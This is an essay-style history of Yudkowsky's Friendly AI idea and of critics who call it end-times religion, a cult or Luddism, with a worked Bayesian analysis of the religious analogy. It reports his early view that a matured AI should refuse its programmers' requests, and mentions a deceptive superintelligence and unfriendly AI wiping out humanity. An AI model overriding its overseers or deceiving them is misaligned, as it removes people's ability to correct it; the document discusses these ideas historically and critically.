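# Friendly AI and the charges of eschatology, cultism and Luddism

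## Friendly AI and the charges made against it

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman artificial intelligence that reliably benefits people, and for the work of designing one. Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, has argued since the early 2000s that someone will probably build a machine more intelligent than humans, and that it may destroy humanity unless its designers choose its goals very carefully. A small group of writers and researchers joined him in making this argument. Critics have called the concern an end-times religion, the group a cult, and its members Luddites, after the English workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816.

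### What "friendly" means

Yudkowsky (2001) gave the first long account of Friendly AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used the term for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He had in mind systems that might quickly improve themselves far beyond the human level, so he ruled out easy safeguards that work only while the AI has limited intelligence, and those that work only while it believes something false. He thought either kind might work for a time and then fail completely.

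A Friendly AI is supposed to be a mind rather than a tool. Yudkowsky's example of a tool is a toaster oven, which has no idea what it is for and will burn bread as readily as brown it. Once a Friendly AI has grown up, it is supposed to refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from anybody else. The trouble with an obedient machine is that it is only as good as whoever gives the orders. Yudkowsky's answer to the question of who he was to decide what counts as friendly was "Absolutely nobody!", and he said that the target was Martin Luther King rather than a lumbering robot.

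Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently advanced AI to be able to rewrite its own goals, and he did not think that anyone could stop it. His answer was to build one that would not want to. He argued that Gandhi could have become evil but had no reason to, because he cared about people and an evil Gandhi would have hurt them. Friendliness in this sense is not a matter of good manners, since a machine that is merely polite has no such reason to stay polite.

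That leaves the question of whose values the machine should have. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed looking for what all humans share. He argued that if everyone's wishes were combined, the selfish ones would mostly cancel because each favors a different person, while the altruistic ones would add up, much as light waves do in a laser. He guessed that at least 95% of people would agree that an AI behaves badly if it exterminates humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and said that any workable definition has to get at least that case right.

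By late 2008 Yudkowsky had a more abstract version. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he insisted that programmers should not install their own favourite values in an AI, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. They should have it work out what the whole species would want after reflection, and then provide that. Hanson replied in the comments that even a very abstract love would still be Yudkowsky's own, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who offers to split a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it.

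The two men were arguing partly over whether such a machine would be "a God to rule over us all". Yudkowsky rejected the phrase. He imagined a superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and folds itself up when it is no longer needed. But his earlier writing suggests where the phrase came from. In 2001 he had discussed an AI that serves as the operating system for all the matter in a solar system, and had called the AI he hoped to build "a messenger to send on ahead to find humanity's destiny".

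### The movements and organisations

Most of the people in these disputes came out of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed their present biological limits. Bostrom (2005), a philosopher and one of the movement's organisers, called it loosely defined and about two decades old. The movement's largest membership organisation is Humanity+, called the World Transhumanist Association until 2008. Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), in 2004, and it attracted transhumanists with more left-wing politics.

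The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people change the world faster than people can foresee. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) did the most to establish the idea. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, thought that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than humans, and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth.

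Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) to act on that prospect. According to a note he later added to his planning document *The Plan to Singularity*, the institute was created in July 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In 2009 he also started LessWrong, a site for discussing how to reason well, where much of the later argument over Friendly AI took place.

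### Kurzweil's forecast and SIAI's

Many critics treat SIAI as if it worked for Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made the Singularity famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The confusion is understandable, since Kurzweil also called himself a "Singularitarian". According to LessWrong's entry on the word, he used it for his own vision of technology improving the world, whereas Yudkowsky had used it for activists.

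The two men were making different predictions. Computing power has grown exponentially for a long time, and Kurzweil expects this to continue, leading to a Singularity in about 2045. He has called the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian, but the book is largely about how much this continued growth will improve life.

On his website, Yudkowsky described accelerating change as one of three schools of thought about the Singularity, and said that his own version had little to do with Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. He was concerned with the first mind able to modify itself precisely. He argued that such a mind will tend to keep its initial motives, so its goals may determine the future of everything that comes from Earth. Nothing about accelerating change ensures that those goals will be good. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that the default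 outcome is an unfriendly AI built by researchers with shallow insights, and that its values would drift while it improved itself and then become permanently fixed.

So an objection to one view may well not apply to the other. If the growth of computing power levels off, Kurzweil's date of 2045 becomes hard to defend. SIAI's claim is at most delayed, because it concerns what happens once somebody has built a self-improving machine, however long that takes. Evidence that self-improvement runs into diminishing returns weakens the case for SIAI's sudden leap but has little effect on the case for a gradual rise like Kurzweil's. The complaint that believers are sitting back and waiting for paradise also fits Kurzweil's readers better than SIAI's supporters, who expect to die if nobody does the work.

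It would be a better defence of SIAI if Yudkowsky had always held SIAI's later view. He had not.

### From "as fast as possible" to safety first

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page in a mailing-list message headed *Sites*. The page offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Four years later he still wanted to get there quickly, and he wrote a creed for people who felt the same, although he denied that it was a creed.

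In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works towards it. He listed four principles as part of the definition (Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism) and five more as descriptions of what Singularitarians tend to think (Apotheosis, Solidarity, Intelligence, Independence and Nonsuppression). He wrote that someone could reject the descriptive principles and still be a Singularitarian.

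The list includes "Apotheosis", used in roughly its literal sense of raising a human to a god. Under that heading Yudkowsky held out the prospect of "the true Utopia", in which every human being would live forever and grow endlessly in mind and strength. He wrote of working to stop child abuse, poverty, old age and death, "All of it. Permanently." But in the same passage he wrote, "It's not a promise." He allowed that it might be impossible, and that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up into spare atoms.

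"Nonsuppression" is there as well, and it forbids Singularitarians to obstruct technologies they fear. This was a real sacrifice for Yudkowsky, who believed that nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules, would lead to a short war across the whole planet, and who wanted AI to arrive before it. He gave several reasons for leaving nanotechnology alone:

- For every person who loves one technology and fears another there is probably someone with the opposite view, and if the two sabotage each other both lose.
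- A ban in the democracies would hand the work to rogue states and terrorists.
- Fear spreads, so a law against nanotechnology would soon become a law against AI.
- People cannot trust their own judgement of the future far enough to coerce others on the strength of it.

He had suggested the idea much less confidently in September 1999. In a mailing-list message titled *Principle of Nonsuppression*, he said he was "still running the numbers" and that if other people got AI regulated, he might have to push for rules on nanotechnology in return.

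Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence soon, even though the machines might break people up for their atoms. In the *Principles* he argued that sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He added that even if everyone somehow knew that superintelligence would exterminate humanity, bringing it about might still be a goal worth sharing, because dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than dying of old age. Hardly anyone who now worries about AI, including Yudkowsky himself, would endorse that claim.

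One can watch the view changing inside the document itself. He recalled a time when he was sure that a superintelligent being would also be super-ethical, which he still marked "probably true", and then remarked that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". (The text is a revision of April 2001, so the remark may be later than the first edition.)

Yudkowsky (2008) later gave his own account of the error in a series of autobiographical posts that September. In *Raised in Technophilia* he described a childhood in which the good guys built things and the bad guys regulated them. His father used to say that under the present system the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he traced his old argument that superintelligence would be moral to a mysterious view of what morality is. If goodness is a fact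 about the world, a clever enough machine will find it, so the best thing to do is to build the machine. According to the summary of *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he saw the mistake when he imagined an optimization process, something that steers the world towards a result. Its skill at steering doesn't determine which result it steers towards. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the index to these posts, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the whole change to roughly 2000 to 2003.

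The estimates of difficulty also rose. In *Creating Friendly AI* he expected that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of it, and he wanted it built soon after computers became fast enough. He opposed regulation and thought it practically impossible to deliberately abandon a dangerous technology ("relinquishment"), as the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for in 2000. According to the 2008 list, the same task needs extraordinary effort on several levels, testing cannot guarantee success, and a single misstep could be fatal. By the 2020s he wanted research stopped. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* reports that he favors an indefinite pause because, in his view, nobody yet knows how to program a general AI that will not wipe out humanity.

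Yudkowsky has since declared everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which covers both the *Principles* and *Creating Friendly AI*. A critic who quotes the passage on Apotheosis is therefore quoting something its author has disowned, though the passage remains good evidence of where the movement started.

### Three charges that pull apart

The charge of eschatology is that the forecast of superintelligence is a religious story of destruction and salvation retold in technical language. The charge of cultism is that people who believe the forecast form a closed group and defer to a leader. The charge of Luddism is that their warnings express hostility to technology, or would halt progress if anyone acted on them.

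Yudkowsky anticipated at least the charges of eschatology and cultism. In the *Principles* he required Singularitarians to treat the Singularity as a natural event that people bring about by "button-pushing". Anyone who privately identified it with Armageddon was welcome, so long as they kept quiet about it and kept it out of the engineering. He also wrote that neither he nor SIAI had any authority over other Singularitarians. When a member of a mailing list joked that the group should be called "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky (2000) told him to wash his mouth out with soap, said "This is not a cult", and sent him to read the principle of Independence. None of this is very strong evidence against the charges. Yudkowsky was citing principles he had written himself to show that he had no authority, and a movement could have a rule against religious talk either because it isn't religious or because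 its members worry about how it looks.

The charge of Luddism fits the early Yudkowsky less well. He wrote that everyone in his circle despised Luddites, and he would not support restrictions even on the technology he thought most likely to start a world war. Yet critics have accused him and his colleagues both of loving technology too much and of hating it, sometimes in the same discussion. Asterisk gives the recent example of TESCREAL, an acronym coined by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI industry, for seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they treat as one ideology. They apply it both to Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history.

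Strictly speaking, the accusations can both be true. A person might long for one particular machine and dread every other, which describes SIAI in its first decade fairly well. But then the hostility is towards machines with the wrong goals, and the word "Luddite" has lost most of its meaning. It would also be odd for someone who simply disliked technology to worship it. A critic who makes both charges has to say which machines the believers love, which they fear, and why the difference is not just the one the believers themselves draw.

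### Charges against a claim and charges against people

A critic who argues that a self-improving machine would be slow, or easy to switch off, is attacking a claim. Arguing that Yudkowsky's readers believe him because they are afraid of death, or because all their friends do, attacks the readers instead. That criticism could be entirely correct and the claim could still be true, just as fires are a real risk even though people who sell fire insurance have a motive for talking about them.

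The cult charge belongs almost entirely to the second kind, because a closed group with a revered leader can still believe true things. The charge of Luddism also belongs there when it is about motives. It is different when it is about policy, because whether a pause in research would do more harm than good depends on how great the danger is. A critic therefore cannot use the harm a pause would do to show that the danger is small.

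The end-times charge causes the most confusion because critics use it in two ways. Some argue that people have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong, so a new prediction of this kind deserves a low probability. That argument bears directly on whether the prediction is true. Others argue that people who have lost a religion miss it and have built themselves a substitute, which is a claim about the believers and needs a further step to have any bearing on the machines. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* begins by grouping Yudkowsky with the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as smart people whose beliefs the interviewer finds preposterous. By itself, the comparison shows how the belief strikes the interviewer but gives no reason to expect that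 a superintelligent machine would be harmless.

Not every charge against the believers can be dismissed as a fallacy, though. Few readers can check an argument about self-improving machines, so most rely partly on the judgement of the people who make it. If those people reason badly, punish dissent, or want the conclusion to be true, their confidence is worth less as evidence. This removes a reason to believe the claim without giving a reason to think it false. The reader is left roughly where someone who had never heard of Yudkowsky would be, having to work out from scratch what such a machine might do.

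## The argument that friendly AI repeats religious end-times belief

The charge of eschatology nearly always starts from a comparison between a religious account of the end of the world and a forecast about superintelligent machines. Critics can often point to many similarities, but it is much harder to say what follows from them. Critics have drawn several different conclusions without always noticing that they were different.

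### The likeness, feature by feature

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compared Kurzweil's forecast with a detailed and very popular timetable of the last days published in 1970 by Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical writer. In Lindsey's timetable, Christ lifts everyone who believes in him into the air, almost without warning, in an event called the Rapture. Those left behind go through seven years of Tribulation, in which a false saviour, the Antichrist, first brings peace and then starts all-out war. Christ then returns, destroys his enemies and rules over a restored paradise for a thousand years. Finally, he takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and a new earth.

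Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, found a similar plot in books by Kurzweil and by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci is a scholar of religion, and he had already written an article (2008) and a book (2010) on the same theme. Other critics have added to the comparison, and the matching parts now include at least these:

- The present world is badly wrong. Ancient Jewish and Christian writers blamed evil forces that make good people suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil blame the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades.
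- A prophet announces that all this will end soon. Lindsey expected the end within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948, and Kurzweil also expects his transformation within a generation.
- A catastrophe comes first. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, matches the Tribulation with mass unemployment and social upheaval, and the Antichrist with a deceptive superintelligence.
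- A godlike being arrives. Dale Carrico (2007), in *Superlative Church*, accused futurists of offering omnipotence, omniscience and omnibenevolence, the traditional attributes of God, in technological form.
- Only some people get in. For Christians these are the faithful or the elect. Thelot expects that in the AI version they will be the people who can afford the technology.
- The saved receive new bodies. Early Christians expected glorified, angelic ones. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to "upload" their minds, which means copying them into machines, and they think that enough computing power could bring back the dead as simulations.
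- A new world replaces the old one. Moravec imagines robots spreading through space and leaving behind them a universe given over to thought. Kurzweil describes the universe as waking up.

Even the order of events can match. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that some forecasters similarly expect technology to make a paradise on Earth before machines do away with biological life.

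Geraci calls this body of writing "Apocalyptic AI". His definition, which Cole-Turner quotes from the 2010 book, has four parts: a dualistic view of the world, a sense of alienation that makes the dualism painful, a radically transcendent new world that abolishes it, and purified bodies for the people who live there. The dualism of the ancient texts is between good and evil, while for Moravec and Kurzweil it is between mind and body, or software and hardware.

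The religious parallels are explicit. Kurzweil himself called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion, and Geraci credits him for being honest about it.

Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where different religions have accompanied a different view of robots. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them (though he also denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious). The comparison covers only two cultures, and Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion, but most critics who allege a religious origin offer no comparison.

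Geraci wants the religious content of the forecasts made explicit because popular books on robotics influence what governments and companies fund. He says this matters whether or not the predictions are accurate, and he doesn't conclude that they are false.

### Whether the comparison fits SIAI

Geraci identifies two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil as the principal texts of Apocalyptic AI. He names Marvin Minsky, Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and, to a lesser extent, David Levy as supporting authors. His list includes neither Yudkowsky nor SIAI, and the definition fits them much less well.

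Moravec and Kurzweil promise a happy ending. They think technological progress will more or less inevitably produce superhuman machines, and Moravec was relaxed about how the machines would behave because he thought "antisocial software would sell poorly". In the ancient texts, the happy ending is just as certain because God has already decided who wins. A believer in Revelation who learned that God might well lose would have to rethink the whole religion. Yudkowsky promises no happy ending and expects disaster by default.

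Friendly AI also mostly lacks the promise of new bodies. In his Scientific American interview, Yudkowsky told John Horgan that he doubted the first superhuman intelligence would come from merging people with machines. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he had a shot at becoming a superintelligent cyborg, he said he didn't want to be a cyborg. On immortality, he said that living much longer than a few trillion years would require physicists to be wrong about the fate of the universe. He does hope for a very long life, but his argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether minds can be uploaded to computers.

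Yudkowsky's early writing fits the comparison better. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which has a section headed "Apotheosis", would have been decent evidence for Geraci's argument. But even that text lacks the idea that only a chosen few will be saved, because its paradise was meant for everyone.

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, calls transhumanism as a whole a "secularist faith", meaning that it takes over the goals of traditional religion and gives technology a religious significance. But she distinguishes two strands within it. People in the first want to enhance human beings with drugs, gene therapy and the like, which she considers straightforwardly secular. People in the second look forward to immortality inside computers, and she finds an apocalyptic mentality in this strand. SIAI doesn't fit neatly into either. Like the second strand, it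 was concerned with the far future, but it mainly warned about human extinction.

Thelot applies the comparison to "AI doomers" and names Yudkowsky among them. Thelot's template for end-times belief has six stages: a soiled state, a prophecy, a tribulation, an existential risk, a supernatural intervention and a utopia. The prophecy in the general template is a warning of disaster, but in the AI version it is Kurzweil's promise that AI will free people from their mortal bodies. The existential risk two stages later is Yudkowsky's. If the stages come from two groups of people who disagree with each other, their combined resemblance to the plot of Revelation is weak evidence of what either group believes.

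Thelot also writes that in both stories paradise requires the cataclysm. This is true of Lindsey, whose readers can look past the Tribulation to what follows. For Yudkowsky the two are alternatives, because the cataclysm would leave nobody alive to enjoy the paradise.

The intervention stage does fit SIAI uncomfortably well. In it, a few gifted technologists rescue everyone else by working out how to give the machine the right goals. Critics would have a stronger case for the religious comparison if they started with this stage rather than with uploading.

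### "The rapture of the nerds"

The comparison's nickname dates from the late 1990s and seems to come from Ken MacLeod's 1998 science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division*. Cosma Shalizi's review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, gives the wording as "the Rapture for nerds". The more familiar version owes a lot to Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross (2006), who collected two jointly written stories under the title *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Doctorow acknowledged that they had "nicked" it from MacLeod. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of the book, a reader was sure he had seen the phrase before, and another participant told him that MacLeod had used it, "approximately", in *The Cassini Division*.

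Geraci counts Stross and Doctorow among the novelists who spread Apocalyptic AI, although neither endorses it. In one of Stross's novels, the machines use uploaded human minds as currency. Geraci argues that readers who have enjoyed a few such stories will find the underlying ideas familiar, so the writers who made fun of the Singularity may also have helped to popularize it. The joke annoyed people who took the forecast seriously, and Steven Kaas titled his rebuttal "Rapture of the Nerds, Not".

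Carrico, who has a doctorate in rhetoric, was serious when he repeatedly attacked transhumanists and Singularitarians as a "Robot Cult" on his blog in 2007. In *Superlative Church* he complained that futurists had spent two decades repeating the same vision, with either ecstasy or dread, while insisting that everything was about to change. He called faith "perfectly unobjectionable" as a way of finding meaning and company, but objected that these believers mistook themselves for champions of science and expected everyone else to agree with them.

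Carrico also thought the faith did harm in the present. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the word processor that "corrects" things that aren't mistakes. Carrico blamed this on programmers who were so sure real AI was coming that they put up with a program that only acted as if it had judgement. The transhumanist Giulio Prisco replied that he also expected real AI fairly soon, and that he always switched the feature off.

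It is hard to tell whether Carrico thought the forecasts were false. One commenter complained that he had never explained exactly why the predictions were wrong. A regular on the blog who signed himself "jimf" answered that Carrico had never said they couldn't come true, only that they didn't deserve such fervent belief. In the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (Carrico, 2007), Carrico first refused to discuss how feasible superintelligence was until its advocates could say what "intelligent" means. But later in the same comment he put two routes to it "sufficiently close to zero probability" that comparing them was a waste of time. Comparing the movement to a church doesn't obviously support such a confident estimate.

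### What the likeness could prove

In May 2011, the day before a supposed Second Coming, Wesley J. Smith published *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* in First Things. He asked whether the Singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture", then asked a very different question: "Or at least, aren't the same impetuses at work?"

At least three arguments tend to run together at this point:

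- The argument from descent: the idea comes from religion, so it is false.
- The argument from wishes: the idea satisfies a wish, so people who believe it are not justified.
- The argument from past failures: the idea has the form of many prophecies that have failed, so it is improbable.

Only the argument from past failures bears directly on whether the forecast is true.

The argument from descent is the weakest as it stands, because an idea with religious origins can still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what is now the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because of its resemblance to Genesis.

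A better version of the argument is that Western writers would have come to believe in a machine apocalypse whatever the evidence, because their culture had already made the story familiar. This is a debunking argument, an attempt to show that a belief is unjustified by pointing to what caused it. Geraci's comparison with Japan gives it some support, but it works only against people who have no other reasons for the belief. An argument that self-improving machines would be hard to control is good or bad regardless of whether its author grew up with the Book of Revelation.

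Yudkowsky's rejection of religion doesn't answer the argument from descent, because a person can reject God and still keep the end-times story. When Horgan asked whether he was religious in any way, Yudkowsky said no. He added that humanity should treat religion as a person ought to treat a mistake, by saying "Oops", admitting to not having been even a little right, and getting on with life. This rules out the idea that he is secretly devout, but almost all the writers Geraci discusses also reject the God of the Bible.

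The argument from wishes deserves more respect, at least when critics aim it at Kurzweil. He and Moravec offer endless life and the return of the dead, which is roughly what most people would ask for, and such a convenient belief ought to make anyone suspicious. The best reply appeared in the first comment on *The Superlative Summary*, which is unsigned, though others in the thread addressed its author as "Utilitarian". The commenter restated Carrico's views as ten numbered claims and answered most of them. The eighth claim was that Singularitarians are religious cultists, "with all the trappings of eschatology". The commenter agreed that some of the motives were similar, but pointed out that the motives for using homeopathy and antibiotics are similar too.

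People take homeopathic pills and antibiotics for the same reason, to get better, but only antibiotics cure bacterial infections. Researchers had to study the medicines to learn this, because studying the patients' hopes would not have revealed it. The reply answers the argument from wishes and most of the argument from descent, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is more like an antibiotic than a homeopathic pill. The commenter claimed that the substance of the forecast was "vastly, vastly" better supported than any religious claim, but didn't make the case there.

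"jimf" objected that nobody inside the movement could examine the substance impartially, because of the "cultism". If that were true, it would be a reason to have outsiders examine it rather than to skip the examination.

Yudkowsky gave Horgan much the same answer as the anonymous commenter, but less politely. Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy and asked why he was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky said. If an AI can improve its own design, each improvement might lead to a bigger one, or the gains might shrink until progress stalls. Yudkowsky argued that the outcome depends on facts about algorithms, and that some people will be escapist either way. He drew a comparison with goblins in a closet, saying the proper reason to disbelieve in them is that somebody looked, though plenty of people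 disbelieve because the belief is childish.

The argument from wishes also works poorly against SIAI because hardly anyone wishes for extinction. Beth Singler may have an answer. According to Geraci and Robinson, she argues in a 2019 paper that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair in apocalyptic visions of AI. This is psychologically plausible, and it would explain why optimists and pessimists about AI so often attend the same conferences. But if the same anxiety leads some people to expect paradise and others to expect extinction, identifying it doesn't help anyone work out which to expect.

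### How far the form should lower credence

Geraci and Robinson's symposium grew out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England, at the former home of the Panacea Society. The society's members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford and that Jesus would join them there. The last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after spending most of her life waiting for him. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, none of which has come true.

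This is the argument from past failures, and it is a respectable way to reason. If someone phones to say that you have won a lottery you never entered, you are right to doubt it without investigating, because such calls usually turn out to be false. But how much doubt is appropriate depends on how often false claims take the same form and how often true ones do.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks the forecast of danger has a 20% chance of being true, as if it were drawn from 100 similar claims, 20 true and 80 false. If 80% of the false claims and 60% of the true ones have a religious form, then 64 false claims and 12 true ones have it. A claim with that form therefore has a 12 in 76 chance of being true, or about 16%. The critic's point is valid, and it lowers the estimate by about four percentage points.

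If only 20% of true claims had a religious form and everything else stayed the same, there would still be 64 false claims with the form but only 4 true ones. A claim with the form would then have 4 chances in 68 of being true, or about 6%, well below the initial 20%. If the form were equally common among true and false claims, the credence would stay at 20%.

The general rule is Bayes's theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

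odds after = odds before × (share of true claims with the form ÷ share of false claims with the form)

A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 60/80 gives 3 to 16, and multiplying by 20/80 gives 1 to 16.

Supporters of Friendly AI can hardly object to the method, since Yudkowsky applied it to a Mormon claim in the same interview. Mormons are told that they will recognise the truth of the Book of Mormon by a burning sensation in their hearts. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect such a feeling will quite often have it even if the book is false, so the feeling is weak evidence that the book is true. By the same reasoning, a forecast's resemblance to religious belief is weak evidence against it if true forecasts quite often resemble religious belief too.

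A critic who dismisses warnings because they resemble end-times belief has to show that warnings that come true rarely resemble it, and critics almost never try. The list of 200 failed dates covers only false claims. Lindsey said that the test of any kind of prediction is its record of fulfilment, and his 40 years from 1948 ran out around 1988, but that only adds one more failure to a number everyone already agreed was large. Thelot infers from the resemblance that warnings about AI are "of less concern in the making of policy". To support that conclusion, Thelot would also need to count the warnings of disaster that turned out to be right.

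No true warning of human extinction could appear in a historical record, because nobody would be around to write it down. A fair sample of warnings therefore has to use smaller disasters, such as wars, epidemics and floods, including those that people prevented because someone warned them.

Thelot's template is also loose enough to include secular stories, and one of Thelot's own examples is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. An astronomer's warning about a real asteroid on course for Earth would fit most of the template too, because it would involve a prophecy, a threat to human survival, and salvation through a small group of experts. The anonymous commenter had also brought up asteroids, and thought that serious money for tracking them had come late because people waited for more certainty than they needed. If the resemblance to religion can be this loose, many true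 warnings will have it, so it will barely change how likely anyone thinks a warning is to be true.

A critic could instead narrow the definition to forecasts with a date taken from scripture, a guaranteed victory for the good side and a reward reserved for believers. Such a forecast would deserve very little credence, because very few true warnings have had all those features. But SIAI's forecast has none of them, and Kurzweil's has the guaranteed happy ending and a date that he got by extending a graph. The critic needs a definition narrow enough to exclude the astronomer but broad enough to include Yudkowsky. One may exist, and it would presumably include the small band of rescuers, but Thelot, Smith and Carrico don't supply it.

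People also risk counting the same evidence twice. Many who start at 20% do so because the claim already sounded to them like every other announcement of the end of the world, so they can't lower their estimate again for that reason. The anonymous commenter made a similar point about the poor record of AI predictions. The commenter's estimates already allowed for that record and for the mixed opinions of computer scientists, so hearing that Carrico was more sceptical was no reason to lower them further without a new argument.

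Critics can also make an argument that doesn't depend on counting past prophecies, using a 1982 experiment on professional forecasters that Yudkowsky described to Horgan. One group rated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations with it would then collapse completely. Another group rated the probability of the collapse alone and gave a lower figure, which can't be right, since each added detail makes a story less likely. But added details also make a story more vivid, and a story with the plot of Revelation is already familiar to Western readers. They may therefore find the whole sequence, from the failing body to the thinking universe, much more believable than its parts justify. This argument is stronger against Kurzweil than against SIAI, whose central claim has fewer steps, but critics can still apply it to SIAI's four: someone builds a self-improving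 machine, it becomes far more capable than people, its goals are bad, and nobody can stop it.

The anonymous commenter asked "jimf", who had called the movement's technological projections "extremely, extremely dubious", to express that judgment as a number. "jimf" replied that a number would only give "a false sense of precision and certainty". He was right that nobody could defend an exact figure. But anyone who treats a forecast's religious form as evidence against it is assuming that true warnings have that form less often than false ones, and ought to be able to say whether that means slightly less often or hardly ever.

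## The 2010 dispute over millennial and messianic thinking

James Hughes was a more awkward critic than Geraci and Cole-Turner, who studied the believers from outside, because he had helped to run the movement. By January 2010 he and a colleague, Mike Treder, had decided to leave the board of Humanity+ after eight years. Between 6 January and 1 March, the IEET, which Hughes had co-founded, published his *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes 2010) on its website. The essays set out the questions he thought transhumanists had failed to answer.

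Hughes argued that transhumanism belongs to the Enlightenment and that transhumanists were still having arguments that were 300 years old. This gave him a way to sort the criticisms. The claim that transhumanism endangers the human soul starts from a premise most transhumanists reject, so they can easily dismiss it. Critics are harder to dismiss when pointing out that transhumanists claim to follow reason but believe something reason doesn't support. Hughes's 1 March essay on progress makes a criticism of that sort.

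He objected to certainty, not to utopian hopes. In the introduction to the series he promised to defend such hopes, because he thought optimists such as the Marquis de Condorcet and the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane had done a lot for science and democracy.

### The guarantee of progress

Christians have traditionally expected history to end, by God's decision, in the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth. According to Hughes, most Enlightenment thinkers still believed that the outcome was guaranteed, but they replaced the Kingdom with endless human self-improvement. Kant wrote in 1784 of "a hidden plan of nature". In his last book, published posthumously in 1795, Condorcet argued that progress would vary in speed but never reverse, and he hoped that people would one day die only of accidents or very slow decay. Hughes followed the historian Carl Becker in seeing this belief in progress as a secular form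 of Christian eschatology, but he admitted that the fit was imperfect, since in the usual Christian story very little improves until Christ returns.

Hughes rejected the idea that progress is inevitable because he could find no scientific support for it. Natural selection, as he put it, leaves humanity on "a random walk through a mine field". He then used the idea's religious ancestry to explain why people who pride themselves on being scientific are so attached to a guarantee that science doesn't offer. Ancestry alone would be a weak argument against the idea, so he was right to address the scientific support first, which few of the critics who compare the Singularity to the Rapture do.

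One of his examples is Darwin, who reasoned that since no cataclysm had ever wiped out all life, we can look forward to a secure and very long future. This reasoning is flawed because nobody could ever observe that all life had been wiped out. Condorcet was more careful and made an exception for "a general cataclysm", which Bostrom and SIAI spent most of their time worrying about.

Kurzweil is the main modern target of Hughes's essay. Hughes complained that Kurzweil called his trendlines unstoppable because they had continued through wars and depressions, and that he gave little weight to the ways superintelligent machines might turn out badly. Other transhumanists had been less sure. Max More, who led the movement's libertarian wing in the 1990s, made "Perpetual Progress" the first of his principles in 1998, but in 2002 told Kurzweil he did not think the leap beyond humanity was inevitable.

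Very little of this applies to SIAI, which expected disaster by default. Hughes's complaint about SIAI was different and came from a chapter he had published in 2008.

### Four biases

The chapter, "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats", appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. Hughes argued in it that millennialism, the belief in a coming total transformation of the world, turns up in many civilisations and also among people with no religion. He thought that it produces four characteristic biases:

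- certainty of utopia, the belief that a perfect world is bound to come;
- certainty of apocalypse, the belief that catastrophe is bound to come;
- fatalism, the belief that nothing people do will affect the outcome;
- messianic faith, the misplaced belief that particular people or acts have a magical power to prevent the apocalypse and bring about utopia.

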